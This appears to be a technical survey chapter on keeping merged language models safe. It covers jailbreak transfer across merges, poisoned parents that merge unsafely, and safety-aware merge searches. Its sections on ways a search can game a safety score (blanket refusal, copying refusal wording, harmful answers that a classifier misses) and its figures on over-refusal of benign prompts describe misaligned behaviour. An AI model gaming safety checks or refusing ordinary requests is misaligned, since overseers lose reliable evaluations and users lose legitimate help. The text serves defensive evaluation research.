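A better test of the agreement claim is to merge parents that all refuse harmful requests. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, fine-tuned several chat models, including Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-7B-it, on general instructions, mathematics and code, and merged the results by adding task vectors. They describe all the parents as safety-aligned, yet the same jailbreak text could draw harmful answers from different merges of one chat model.

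The parents may have the same weakness, so this does not by itself refute the agreement claim. Zhe and colleagues trace the weakness to the pretrained model that all the parents descend from. But a developer can't assume that a merge will resist jailbreaks just because its parents are considered aligned.

The set-up even favoured safety in one respect. The base was already a chat model with safety training, so the merging formula added the parents' changes to a model that already refused, and no coefficient could scale that original training. When the base has only been pre-trained, the refusals are part of the parents' task vectors, so every coefficient affects them. The recipes were also fixed in advance, whereas a search might have chosen larger or negative coefficients that overwhelmed the base's refusals.

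The parents in these experiments were also ordinary models that nobody had tampered with. An attacker can prepare parents that each pass safety tests but produce an unsafe merge.

### What tests of the parents can establish

If the agreement claim were always true, a merge could fail only on prompts where at least one parent failed, so its failure rate on a safety test could not exceed the sum of the parents' rates. A merge of three parents that each scored 98 would score at least 94, and a merge of ten such parents would score at least 80. Even under this favourable assumption, a merge could fail a test with a threshold of 95 that all its parents passed.

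Without that assumption, a developer can't infer limits on the merge's behaviour from the parents' scores. The scores can still reveal a parent that rarely refuses, which is a good reason to leave it out or test the merge more carefully. But they don't show where between two parents a behaviour will change, or how a merge will behave if its recipe falls outside the averaging range. An average score can also hide uneven behaviour within the merge. Song and Zheng note that a merged model's safety may depend on its level of capability, and recommend checking whether alignment is consistent across levels as well as measuring it overall.

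A developer who keeps each parent's answer to every prompt, and not just its total score, can test the merge separately on the prompts that every parent refused. If the merge gives unsafe answers only to other prompts, at least one parent shares each failure, and replacing that parent may help. If the merge answers prompts that all the parents refused, the problem comes from how the recipe combines the parents, and choosing parents with higher safety scores may not fix it.

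## Adding safety to the score

A search reliably favours safe merges only if its fitness depends on safety. After their capability-only searches produced merges that refused far fewer harmful requests, Hammoud and colleagues repeated the searches with a second fitness term that rewards refusing such requests. They treated safety as another skill for the merge to take from its parents, like biology or mathematics.

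### A weighted sum

The method needs harmful questions and examples of refusals to imitate. Hammoud and colleagues had an uncensored model write the questions, because a safety-trained model might decline to. The questions covered 14 topics, including weapons, self-harm and financial crime. Every parent responded to every question, and Llama Guard 2 identified the refusals. The researchers kept one refusal per question, chosen at random if several parents refused, and discarded questions that no parent refused. For domain knowledge, they used questions and answers written by the experts, as in the capability-only searches. Each set had 1,000 items.

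The fitness of a candidate merge is

fitness = S + αD

where S is minus the merge's average cross-entropy loss on the refusals, D is minus its average loss on the domain answers, and α sets how much the domain term counts. Hammoud and colleagues call the total a loss, which a search would normally minimize, but the minus signs mean that the search has to maximize it. A merge that gave every reference answer a probability of 1 would score 0, and all others score below that.

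In an invented example, merge X is better at reproducing the refusals and merge Y at reproducing the domain answers.

| Merge | S | D | Fitness with α = 0.3 | Fitness with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.40 | −0.80 | −0.64 | −1.20 |
| Y | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −1.10 |

X wins when α is 0.3 and Y wins when it is 1. Even when α is 1, whichever of safety and knowledge varies more among the candidates has more influence on their ranking.

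### What the safety term gained

The table shows the results with the safety term. The figures in brackets are changes from the same method without the term. For the last pool, accuracy is measured on ARC and WinoGrande.

| Parents | Method | Alignment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | TIES | 78.1 (+16.5) | 54.2 (+2.2) |
| | DARE-TIES | 78.3 (+17.7) | 54.0 (+2.3) |
| | SLERP | 77.6 (+5.7) | 54.0 (+1.1) |
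| | LM-Cocktail | 74.4 (+1.9) | 53.2 (−0.1) |
| LLaMA, OpenBioLLM | TIES | 96.0 (+16.2) | 73.6 (+0.4) |
| | DARE-TIES | 96.1 (+16.0) | 73.8 (0.0) |
| | SLERP | 90.7 (+4.7) | 74.2 (0.0) |
| | LM-Cocktail | 94.1 (+1.5) | 74.0 (−0.1) |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | TIES | 76.6 (+27.5) | 59.6 (+3.4) / 75.2 (+2.0) |
| | DARE-TIES | 81.1 (+32.8) | 59.6 (+2.6) / 73.7 (−0.3) |
| | LM-Cocktail | 65.3 (+3.0) | 58.3 (+0.3) / 74.1 (+0.5) |

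Alignment rose in all 11 comparisons. With TIES, it rose from 61.6 to 78.1 in the first pool, from 79.8 to 96.0 in the second and from 49.1 to 76.6 in the third. In the biomedical pool, this meant about 70 unsafe answers instead of about 350. No merge lost more than 0.3 points of accuracy, and some gained slightly.

The bracketed gains overstate what the safety term adds, because the capability-only searches did unusually badly on the expert-written questions. The safety-aware TIES merges beat grid search, a stronger baseline that also ignored safety, by 5.4 and 6.7 points in the two-parent pools but by only 0.1 with three parents. The run with real test questions also suggests a smaller gain than the bracketed figures, with the safety term raising the biomedical TIES merge's score by 6.5 points, from 89.7 to 96.2. That improvement is still worthwhile, since it reduces the number of unsafe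 answers from about 180 to about 65.

The accuracy gains also disappear with real questions, where both merges scored 73.8. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that the extra safety data had kept the search from settling on poor coefficients. The more useful finding is that adding safety did not measurably reduce accuracy. If many recipes are almost equally capable, a search can pick a safer one with little or no loss of capability. The same might not be true of an expert whose useful knowledge is itself hazardous.

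LM-Cocktail gained little from adding refusals to the data because it does not search, and the refusals shift its mixing weights only slightly. The evolutionary searches each took about 45 minutes on four A100 GPUs, so compute is not a major obstacle.

### How much the settings matter

Hammoud and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, using TIES in the biomedical pool.

| Settings | Alignment | Accuracy |
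|---|---|---|
| Standard: α = 0.3, 1,000 questions of each kind, 100 steps | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| α raised to 1 | 88.9 | 73.4 |
| Only 500 questions of each kind | 93.0 | 73.8 |
| Only 200 questions of each kind | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| Search cut to 50 steps | 95.7 | 73.2 |
| Search extended to 200 steps | 97.3 | 72.2 |
| Search extended to 300 steps | 96.3 | 72.8 |

Results varied little for α up to 0.5. Raising it to 1 lowered alignment by seven points without improving accuracy. This fits the earlier suspicion that the domain term rewards sounding like the expert more than having its knowledge. The researchers chose 0.3 because it gave the highest accuracy, apparently on the same tests they report, and then used it for the other pools.

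Accuracy stayed competitive even when α was 0, which made the search score only refusals. This seems odd at first, because such a search could have returned a model close to LLaMA, which scored only 68.9 on the biomedical tests. One possible reason is that some of the reference refusals came from OpenBioLLM. If it refused the generated questions as often as it refuses BeaverTails prompts, it supplied about a quarter of those refusals, and a merge would need some of OpenBioLLM to match their wording.

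The three-point dip at 500 questions is probably due to chance in the data or the search, since more examples should not make a merge less safe. If chance can change a score by that much, the differences between 50 and 300 steps may also mean nothing. Hammoud and colleagues interpret those differences as a trade-off in which longer searches gain alignment and lose accuracy because refusing is harder to transfer than knowledge. The results fit that pattern between 100 and 200 steps, but the pattern reverses between 200 and 300.

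### Why the merge stayed below its safest parent

The Mistral and MAmmoTH merge scored 78.1, compared with 91.5 for Mistral, and gave about 380 unsafe answers to Mistral's 147. Its score was almost exactly the average of its two parents' scores, whereas the biomedical merge came within two points of LLaMA.

A coefficient of zero for MAmmoTH's task vector would have left Mistral unchanged, with all its refusals, but other recipes had higher fitness scores, partly because the domain term rewards MAmmoTH's answers. The recipe also offers few ways to keep MAmmoTH's scientific knowledge without the rest of what it learned. The coefficient and the share of changes to keep both apply to everything MAmmoTH learned, including its tendency to answer harmful questions.

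The safety term may also have moved the merge away from Mistral. MAmmoTH refuses 64.8% of BeaverTails prompts, so by the same estimate as for OpenBioLLM, it wrote roughly a third of the reference refusals. If so, the search partly rewarded merges for refusing in MAmmoTH's words. Taking refusals only from the safest parent would be an easy change to test. Hammoud and colleagues don't report the winning coefficients, so none of these explanations is certain.

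The method also assumes that at least one parent is well aligned, as Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge. The parents supply the refusals to imitate, and the search can only recombine the changes that the parents contain. A developer could use refusals from an outside model instead, but there might be no merge recipe that reproduces them. Because the method discards questions that no parent refused, the fitness never includes the requests that the merge is most likely to answer.

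### Keeping a Pareto front

With a weighted sum, the developer must choose α before seeing how the choice affects safety and capability. The developer can instead score the two separately and keep every candidate that is a reasonable compromise between them. *Merge and Guide* (2025) recommends this for helpfulness and harmlessness, on the grounds that they often conflict and no single model can fully achieve both.

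The candidates to keep are those on the Pareto front, meaning no other candidate dominates them by being at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Here are five invented merges, with the weighted sum safety + α × capability for three values of α.

| Merge | Capability | Safety | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 98 | 123 | 148 | 198 |
| B | 54 | 91 | 118 | 145 | 199 |
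| C | 60 | 88 | 118 | 148 | 208 |
| D | 53 | 89 | 115.5 | 142 | 195 |
| E | 58 | 85 | 114 | 143 | 201 |

B dominates D, and C dominates E. No merge dominates A, B or C, so those three form the front. A developer who requires a safety score of at least 90 would want B, the most capable merge that qualifies.

No weighted sum ranks B first, because B beats A only when α is above 1.75 (91 + 54α > 98 + 50α) and beats C only when α is below 0.5 (91 + 54α > 88 + 60α). At α = 1, A and C tie for first place and B is three points behind.

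The shape of the front explains why no α selects B. On a graph of safety against capability, merges with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line. Maximizing the sum means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last candidate. The straight line from A to C passes above B (at B's capability of 54, it is at a safety of 94), so the sliding line always reaches A or C after B. If the front bulged outwards, every point on it would have some α that selects it.

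Dents are plausible when one of the objectives is safety. When Hu and colleagues mixed a little of the base model into Gemma's instruct version, most of the drop in its toxicity score came with the first 10%. If capability or calibration improves gradually while safety falls steeply and then levels off, the mixtures lie below the straight line between the two endpoints. A search using a weighted sum would then jump from one endpoint to the other as α changed.

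### How NSGA-II finds a front

NSGA-II is an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives, and Akiba and colleagues had already suggested it for merging in 2024. It starts with a population of random recipes. To make a new recipe, it draws two recipes at random and keeps the better one, picks a mate the same way, then blends the two winners' settings and adds a small random change. Once it has a full batch of new recipes, it builds and scores the models.

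The algorithm then pools old and new recipes and sorts them into layers. The first layer is the Pareto front of the whole pool, the second is the front of what remains after removing the first, and so on. In the example, A, B and C make up the first layer and D and E the second. The algorithm fills the next generation from the first layer downwards, so with three places it would consist of A, B and C. If only part of a layer fits, the algorithm favours recipes whose scores are far from their neighbours', which keeps a range of compromises in the population.

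### Searches that return a front

Three recent searches use several objectives.

| Search | Source | Algorithm | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-MO | Li and colleagues | Bayesian optimization | Broad knowledge, mathematics, small total change to the weights |
| MOBO-Merge | Agarwal and colleagues | Bayesian optimization | Instruction following, mathematics and, with three parents, code |
| Evo-L2S | Iacobelli and colleagues | NSGA-II | Mathematics, short answers |

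*It's Morphing Time* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in August 2026) introduced MM-MO, which tests only 30 recipes, ten at random and then four rounds of five. The paper compared it with CMA-ES, run on an average score for the same number of trials. In a merge of three Qwen models, CMA-ES solved more GSM8K problems (62.0% against 57.8%) but many fewer programming problems in the HumanEval test (34.8% against 55.5%). This is weaker evidence for separate objectives than it looks, because 30 trials is only about three generations of CMA-ES.

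The breakdown of MM-MO's results also gives less support for optimizing separate objectives. Bayesian optimization with two objectives averaged 57.8 across four tests, while single-objective versions that scored only knowledge or only mathematics averaged 58.6 and 58.0. The full method, which adds a third objective and two refinements to how it proposes recipes, reached 59.5. MM-MO also selects a single recipe at the end, so the developer can't choose among different compromises.

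The third objective adds up the sizes of all the differences between the merge and the base model and rewards a small total, to avoid overfitting to the search problems. The base here is a pre-trained model, so the differences include any safety training the parents received, and shrinking them could weaken the merge's refusals. If the base were a safety-trained assistant, the same objective would help preserve refusals.

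Agarwal and colleagues measure progress by hypervolume, the area that the front covers above a fixed reference point. In the example, with the reference point at a capability of 45 and a safety of 80, A, B and C together cover an area of 182, while A and C alone cover 170. B therefore adds 12, even though it lies in the dent, and dominated merges like D and E add nothing. MOBO-Merge chooses each new recipe to maximize the expected increase in this area. With more than two objectives, the area becomes a volume.

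Agarwal and colleagues show fronts that differ by model family. In one run with Qwen, some merges beat both parents on both instruction following and mathematics, so there was little trade-off between the two. In one run with Llama, no merge matched the better parent on both. They searched on 30% of each test's questions and rescored the resulting fronts on the other 70%. A safety objective would need the same precaution.

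*Multi-objective Evolutionary Merging Enables Efficient Reasoning Models* (Iacobelli, Minut and colleagues, 2026) presents Evo-L2S, a method intended to shorten reasoning without losing accuracy. It merges a DeepSeek model that reasons at length with a Qwen mathematics model whose answers are about one-fifth as long, and there is only one coefficient to choose. NSGA-II ran for ten generations of 20 recipes, scoring each recipe on 50 problems. The researchers chose these problems by testing ten evenly spaced merges and keeping the problems on which the merges' results differed most. If a share p of merges solves a problem, two merges drawn at random will differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

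The 7-billion-weight version produced a merge that wrote 58% less than the DeepSeek parent and scored 58.4% on average, compared with the parent's 59.2%. For a model with 14 billion weights, Iacobelli and colleagues report a steeper front, meaning that accuracy falls more as output gets shorter. Some merges that were on the front for the 50 search problems were dominated on the full tests.

Their single-objective searches are the closest parallel to leaving safety out of the fitness score. Searching for accuracy alone shortened answers by only about 38%. Searching for brevity alone shortened them by 71–78% but lowered accuracy by 4.6 to 11.6 points. Neither kind of search found the compromises between these extremes.

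None of these three searches scores refusals. In related work, *Merge and Guide* names harmlessness as a goal, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) is about using merging to balance helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and *Model Swarms* has a toxicity objective. But the clearest test of refusals in a merge search is Hammoud and colleagues' weighted sum, which returns one model for each α. Scoring refusals in a search with several objectives needs no new algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues state that their objectives can be any criteria, and Song and Zheng recommend searching with several objectives when a merge has to balance safety with reasoning.

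### Scoring well without being safer

A search selects merges by their score. If the safety score can rise without the model becoming safer, a search through hundreds of candidates has a fair chance of finding a merge that scores higher but is no safer.

#### Refusing everything

In Hammoud and colleagues' fitness, the domain term guards against a merge that refuses every request, because a merge that refuses biology questions assigns a low probability to the reference answers. This protection is narrow because ordinary exam questions don't seem dangerous. A merge could answer all of them and still refuse to tell a worried parent which household cleaners are poisonous. The accuracy tests would also miss this problem, because evaluation software usually scores multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the options rather than having the model write a reply.

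The missing objective is helpfulness on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Results from existing merges suggest that it would matter. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging techniques did not resolve the conflict between improving safety and avoiding excessive refusal. The merges that Choudhary and colleagues tested refused most jailbreaks but also refused 19–27% of benign prompts.

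If refusing harmful prompts is its own objective, a merge that refuses everything scores 100 on it. No other merge can beat that score, so this one stays on the Pareto front however badly it does on harmless prompts, unless another merge also scores 100. Scoring harmless prompts as a separate objective makes the fault visible, but the developer still has to reject the model. Combining the two kinds of prompt into one objective removes the advantage of refusing everything. If the score is the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused, a merge that refuses everything gets 100 − 100 = 0, while one that refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones gets 80.

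#### Copying refusal phrases

Hammoud and colleagues' safety term scores the merged model on each token of a reference refusal, given the reference tokens before it, so it does not check what the model would generate on its own. It weights all tokens equally, although the first few largely determine whether a reply is a refusal.

Suppose a refusal has ten tokens. Merge P gives the first a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.99. Merge Q gives the first 0.9 and each of the others 0.85. The average loss per token is about 0.10 for P and 0.16 for Q, so the search ranks P higher. But suppose P also gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 as the first token. If each model picks its most probable token at every step, P will start with "Sure" and comply with the request, while Q would begin the refusal.

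The same term also penalizes good answers that use different words. A merge that responds to a question about self-harm with concern and a helpline number could score lower than one that gives the stock refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

The search would address both problems if it had each candidate write complete answers and scored whether they give the user harmful help. This would take more computation, because writing an answer is slower than scoring an existing one. A judge should read the whole answer, since a program that only looks for an apology would accept a reply that apologizes and then gives harmful instructions. Hammoud and colleagues did have their final merges write full answers to the BeaverTails prompts, so their gains are not an artifact of the loss. The loophole may still be one reason the gains weren't larger.

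#### Satisfying one classifier

Replacing the loss with a judge creates a different weakness, because the search can favor merges whose harmful answers the judge misses. Suppose the judge is a classifier that catches 90% of harmful answers in plain language but only 40% of those in technical jargon. If one merge gives 100 harmful answers in plain language and another gives 150 in jargon, the classifier flags 90 from the first and 60 from the second. The search would choose the second merge, even though it gives more harmful answers.

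In Hammoud and colleagues' experiments, Llama Guard 2 both selected the reference refusals and graded the finished merges. If it mistook some evasive but harmful answers for refusals, the search favored merges that gave similar answers, and the final test counted those answers as safe. The risk is smaller than in the invented case because Llama Guard did not score the candidates during the search. Merges found using generated questions scored almost as well on BeaverTails (96.0) as those found using real BeaverTails questions (96.2). This suggests that the method did not merely fit the uncensored model's way of asking questions, but it does not show that Llama Guard's judgments were correct.

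*AlignMerge* (2025) describes answers from ordinary merges that a toxicity classifier scored as acceptable, even though geometric measures of alignment showed the models moving away from their safety-trained parent. A search could use such a measure as an extra objective. But staying close to a safe parent doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because the parent may have its own faults. The parent in *AlignMerge*, for example, sometimes refused to discuss protests or security training at all.

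The more obvious addition is a second judge with different training. A merge would then have to score well with both judges, which is harder only if they make different mistakes. The search would also optimize against the second judge, so for the final check the developer needs a judge that played no part in the search, and people to read some of the answers.

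## Testing safety on many candidate merges

A search takes much more computation when every candidate writes full answers for a judge to read. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 harmful prompts, the search has to build 1,000 models, generate a million answers and run the judge a million times. Hammoud and colleagues let their models write up to 512 tokens per answer, so a million answers could total 512 million tokens. Judging takes less computation than answering because the judge only returns a short verdict, but each candidate also has to answer the capability questions.

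*MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) reports that one Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, could test eight merges on 1,000 mathematics problems each in 12 hours. At that rate, capability tests alone would take about 62 days for 1,000 merges. Also testing each merge on 1,000 harmful prompts, with answers of similar length, would roughly double that, not counting the time to judge the answers.

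### Scoring a few questions and predicting the rest

MERGE³ gives each candidate only 20 to 100 questions, drawn at random, and predicts how it would do on the others. The predictions use item response theory, a statistical method for designing and scoring exams such as the SAT. The chance that model m answers question i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·γₘ + βᵢ))

where γₘ is a list of 15 numbers describing the model's abilities, αᵢ describes how much the question draws on each ability, and βᵢ is its difficulty. If the relevant abilities exceed the difficulty by 2, the chance is 88%. If they fall short by 2, it is 12%.

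Mencattini and colleagues estimated α and β for each question from the public results of many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They then had each parent answer the whole question set, which gave its γ. For a merge, they assumed that

γ(merge) = Σⱼ ξⱼγⱼ

where γⱼ is the ability list of parent j. The program chooses the numbers ξⱼ that best explain the merge's answers to its few questions. They need not equal the coefficients in the merge recipe. With two parents there are only two numbers to fit instead of 15, which is why so few answers can be enough.

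The first version of the estimate adds the number of questions the merge answered correctly to its predicted chances of answering each remaining question correctly, then divides by the total number of questions. If a merge gets 12 of 20 questions right and the predictions for the other 980 average 50%, the estimate is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 50% = 50.2%, which comes almost entirely from the predictions. A second version averages this estimate with the raw score of 60%, giving 55.1%.

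The second version was usually more accurate. *Model Merging*, a later doctoral thesis by one of the same researchers, reports errors of 3.1 to 5.7 points for this version on five benchmarks. The researchers measured these errors on six public merges that already had leaderboard results. Early generations of a search may include much worse models, for which the estimate could be less accurate.

*MERGE³* (2025) also offers a guarantee: if every estimate is within ε of the true score, the candidate with the best estimate scores at most ε below the best candidate. *Model Merging* corrects this bound to 2ε, because the search may overestimate the winner by ε and underestimate a better candidate by ε. With errors of five points, the chosen merge could be ten points worse than the best available. The argument that the estimates become accurate as the subset grows also assumes that the formula for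 the merge's abilities is correct.

The table shows what the shortcut saved on Japanese mathematics problems. The first row is Akiba and colleagues' merge, with an estimated time.

| Questions per candidate | Candidates | Time on one card | Minutes per candidate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 90 | 49% |
| 100 | 175 | 21 hours | 7.2 | 42% |
| 50 | 175 | 12 hours 20 minutes | 4.2 | 38% |
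| 30 | 175 | 10 hours 30 minutes | 3.6 | 38% |
| 20 | 175 | 10 hours 15 minutes | 3.5 | 34% |

Mencattini and colleagues claim a fifty-fold cut in the computation needed for scoring. The search with 100 questions ran about 70 times faster than the full search. Using fewer questions accounts for a factor of 12, and testing fewer candidates, which any search can do, accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 6. Going from 50 questions to 20 saves little more time, presumably because building and loading each merge takes a few minutes regardless of the number of questions. The accuracy comparison is rougher because the two groups did not use the same parents.

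The merges also ran with 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight with less precision to save memory. Hammoud and colleagues list the effect of quantization on alignment as underexplored. A developer who searches with quantized merges but releases the full-precision version should therefore repeat the safety test on that version.

### Predicting safety from the parents

The assumption about abilities is a reasonable risk for mathematics. Mencattini and colleagues concede that interference between weights can make a merge worse than the formula predicts. They accept this because they are "interested only in evolved models that show a positive performance gain". The main purpose of a safety test, however, is to catch the merges that got worse.

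If the ξ values form an ordinary average, the predicted chance of a safe answer to any prompt lies between the parents' lowest and highest chances. When all the parents are nearly certain to refuse a prompt, the formula predicts that the merge will almost certainly refuse it too. The estimator would then assume the agreement claim, which a safety test should check.

But merges can score below every parent, as Hammoud and colleagues' three-parent merge did. Suppose a merge would answer 50% of 1,000 prompts safely and its least safe parent would answer 65% safely. If the merge answers 10 of 20 tested prompts safely, the formula predicts 65% for the other 980. The first version of the estimate would then be 64.7% and the second 57.4%, both well above the true 50%. The error is also largest for the merges that lost the most safety, so it favours the wrong candidates.

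The published formula does not require the ξ values to be an average, so the fit could place a merge below all its parents. But it could do so only on evidence from the few prompts the merge answered, which seldom reveal rare failures. A merge that answers 2% of harmful prompts unsafely has a 67% chance of answering 20 of them without a failure.

Using the method for safety would also require estimating α and β from many different models' judged answers to each harmful prompt. A more cautious developer could use the estimator only for capability and count actual answers for safety.

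### Dropping weak candidates early

Multi-fidelity search gives every candidate a short test and saves the long test for those that do well. In *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself*, Su and Geiping (2025) used tests of 100, 300 and 1,000 questions to search for a better mathematics merge. Of 500 trials, 263 stopped at 100 questions, 152 used 300 and 85 used all 1,000. The search needed about 157,000 answers, instead of the 500,000 required to test every candidate in full. In a layer-path search with 1,000 trials, they also gave a score of zero to any stack with more than 50 layers, which removed 196 candidates without testing them.

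Unlike MERGE³, this method bases each score on real answers, but a short test can eliminate the better candidate. If two merges are truly 83% and 80% safe and each answers a separate set of 100 prompts, the safer one will score lower about three times in ten. A developer might also save money by running the judge only on finalists, but if capability alone decides the first rounds, the safest candidates may be eliminated before anyone measures their safety.

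Su and Geiping also used a surrogate model, which Bayesian optimization uses to choose which recipes to build next. Their surrogate was a random forest, which averages many decision trees fitted to the results so far. Song and Zheng list related work on fast previews, which estimate how a combination of tasks will turn out before anyone trains on it. Querying a surrogate takes very little compute, but it can only learn from recipes that the search has tested. If refusals collapse between two tested recipes, as the reasoning marker did in the DeepSeek merges, the surrogate may miss the drop. Its predictions are therefore useful for choosing candidates but are a poor substitute for testing the chosen merge.

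### Why the best score is too high

Even when the computer tests every candidate properly, the winner's score is misleading. Suppose 100 candidates are all truly 80% safe, and each answers 200 prompts. The standard error of one score, its typical distance from the truth, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

A single score is as likely to be a little low as a little high, but the search keeps the highest, and the highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the truth. With a true score of 80% and a standard error of 2.8 points, that is 80 + 2.5 × 2.8, or about 87%. The developer would report a seven-point improvement even though no candidate was safer than the others. If the developer accepted any merge scoring at least 85%, at least one of the 100 would almost certainly pass.

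The table gives the average best score when every candidate is truly 80% safe.

| Candidates | 200 prompts each | 1,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 84% | 82% |
| 100 | 87% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 84% |

The error grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of prompts. With only 20 prompts per merge, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of 100 such merges gets a perfect score. Spending less on prompts to pay for more candidates therefore increases the error in two ways.

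These figures assume independent scores, but real candidates usually answer the same prompts. If the prompts happen to be easy, every score rises, which doesn't help one candidate beat another. Merges of the same parents also tend to fail on the same prompts. If the errors in any two candidates' scores have correlation ρ, the average overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the seven points to five, and 0.9 reduces them to about two. If all the candidates give identical answers, choosing among them adds no error.

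Testing every candidate on the same prompts does not make the score trustworthy, however. Easy prompts still inflate every candidate's score, including the winner's. A search that reuses the same prompts over many generations can also settle on recipes that suit those prompts in particular. Repeating the test may not reveal this. Hammoud and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable token, so a repeat would produce the same answers and the same score.

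In a real search, the candidates differ in true safety, so part of the top scorer's lead is real. Suppose their true safety rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If 100 candidates were each scored independently on 200 prompts, the best score would average about 92%, while the merge that earned it would truly be about 88% safe. That merge would be much safer than average, but its score would still be about four points too high. Measuring its true safety requires testing it on new prompts.

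### A clean final test

Before the final test, the developer finalizes the recipe, the numerical precision and any standing instructions to the model. The chosen merge then answers prompts that were not used in the search. Because only one merge is tested, its score is not inflated by picking the luckiest of several candidates. With 1,733 prompts, the size of Hammoud and colleagues' test, the margin of error for a merge that is 80% safe is about 1.9 percentage points.

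This works only if the developer accepts the result. Testing ten finalists on the new prompts and reporting the best score is another small search, which would raise the reported score by about 1.5 points if all ten were equally safe and their scores were independent. If the developer adjusts the recipe after a bad result, the new prompts also become search data, and the next attempt needs a fresh set.

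How much the new prompts differ from the search prompts also matters. Mencattini and colleagues searched on a few translated GSM8K problems and tested on the rest, so the test scores don't reflect lucky fits to the search questions, but both sets have the same style of question. MOBO-Merge used a similar split. Su and Geiping searched on GSM-Plus and tested on GSM8K, which is a separate dataset, but GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems. For safety, a final test set from another source, with different topics and ways of asking, is a stronger check that the merge did not just learn to refuse one style of request.

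Reusing a public model can accidentally cause the search and test problems to overlap. Akiba and colleagues searched for a merge using problems from the GSM8K test set, and Mencattini and colleagues later tested that merge on most of the same set. The overlap could have inflated the merge's 49% score, but it probably made little difference, since the merge had done about as well on problems not used in its search.

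Testing on new prompts doesn't correct the judge's systematic mistakes. If the search selected a merge because the judge missed many of its harmful answers, the same judge will probably miss the same kinds on new prompts. The score will stay high and look like a successful replication, although the merge may be no safer than the merges it outscored.

Hammoud and colleagues used different prompts for the search and the final test, but they used Llama Guard 2 both to select the refusals and to grade the final answers. Luck on the search prompts therefore can't explain their gains, but the classifier's mistakes might. If the researchers kept the final answers, about 19,000 for the 11 merges made with the safety term, a different classifier could regrade them, and no new answers would be needed. If the gains held up, mistakes specific to Llama Guard 2 would be unlikely to explain them.

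A modest sample is enough for the human check. If people read 200 randomly chosen answers marked safe and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all answers marked safe are harmful.

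## Restricting the search or repairing its result

A developer can work on the weights directly instead of scoring every candidate's refusals. They can rule out merges that disturb the weights safety depends on, or correct the winning merge afterwards. Many of these checks need no generated answers or judge, so they avoid most of the work of testing every candidate, but it is difficult to know which weights to protect.

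### Adding an alignment vector

The simplest correction adds safety training back as a task vector. Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, call this MergeAlign. They subtract the pre-trained Llama-3-8B from its instruct version to get an alignment vector, and from a medical or financial expert to get a domain vector. Then they compute

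merged = base + domain vector + alignment vector

The table gives the percentage of answers that classifiers marked safe on BeaverTails and on 659 red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

| Model | BeaverTails | Red-team prompts | Domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained base | 70.9 | 22.6 | 51.6 medical, 68.9 financial |
| Instruct version | 99.3 | 98.8 | 58.1 medical, 70.8 financial |
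| Medical expert | 67.8 | 29.7 | 61.4 |
| Medical merge | 99.7 | 98.3 | 61.3 |
| Financial expert | 79.7 | 53.0 | 74.5 |
| Financial merge | 99.7 | 97.9 | 74.1 |

Both merges were about as safe as the instruct version and about as accurate on medical questions as the medical expert. By comparison, further safety training of all the expert's weights raised its BeaverTails score only to 89.6 and lowered its medical accuracy by nearly three points.

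Both coefficients are 1, so this recipe falls outside what averaging can produce. Thakkar and colleagues found that smaller coefficients did worse but did not try larger ones. Adding an alignment vector also doesn't guarantee a safer model. With Qwen-2.5 models, it made a code expert safer with little loss of performance, but it made a mathematics expert both less safe and worse at mathematics.

### Blending the layers that deviate

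Unlike MergeAlign, which changes every layer, *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) changes only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have departed from safety training. It repairs a single fine-tuned model rather than a merge of several experts. It works on updates from LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices.

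For each adapted matrix, the method first computes V, the aligned model's weights minus the unaligned model's. In the experiments these were the instruct and base versions. It then multiplies the fine-tuning update ΔW by

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

which keeps the part of the update that lies in directions alignment training also changed. Finally, it takes the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. If the cosine is below a threshold, the method replaces the update with

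αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW(safe)

where ΔW(safe) comes from a copy of the model fine-tuned on harmful prompts with safe answers. The best thresholds were around 0.6 to 0.8, and the best α was between 0.6 and 0.9.

Suppose that alignment training changed only the first of a layer's two outputs. Projecting a fine-tuning update of (3, 4) onto that output gives (3, 0), and the cosine between the two is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, this cosine is too low, so the method blends the layer with the safe one. An update of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.8, so the method leaves the layer unchanged.

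Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four assistants on GSM8K and measured how often they gave harmful answers to the DirectHarm prompts.

| Model | Harmful before fine-tuning | Harmful after | Harmful after repair | GSM8K after fine-tuning | GSM8K after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
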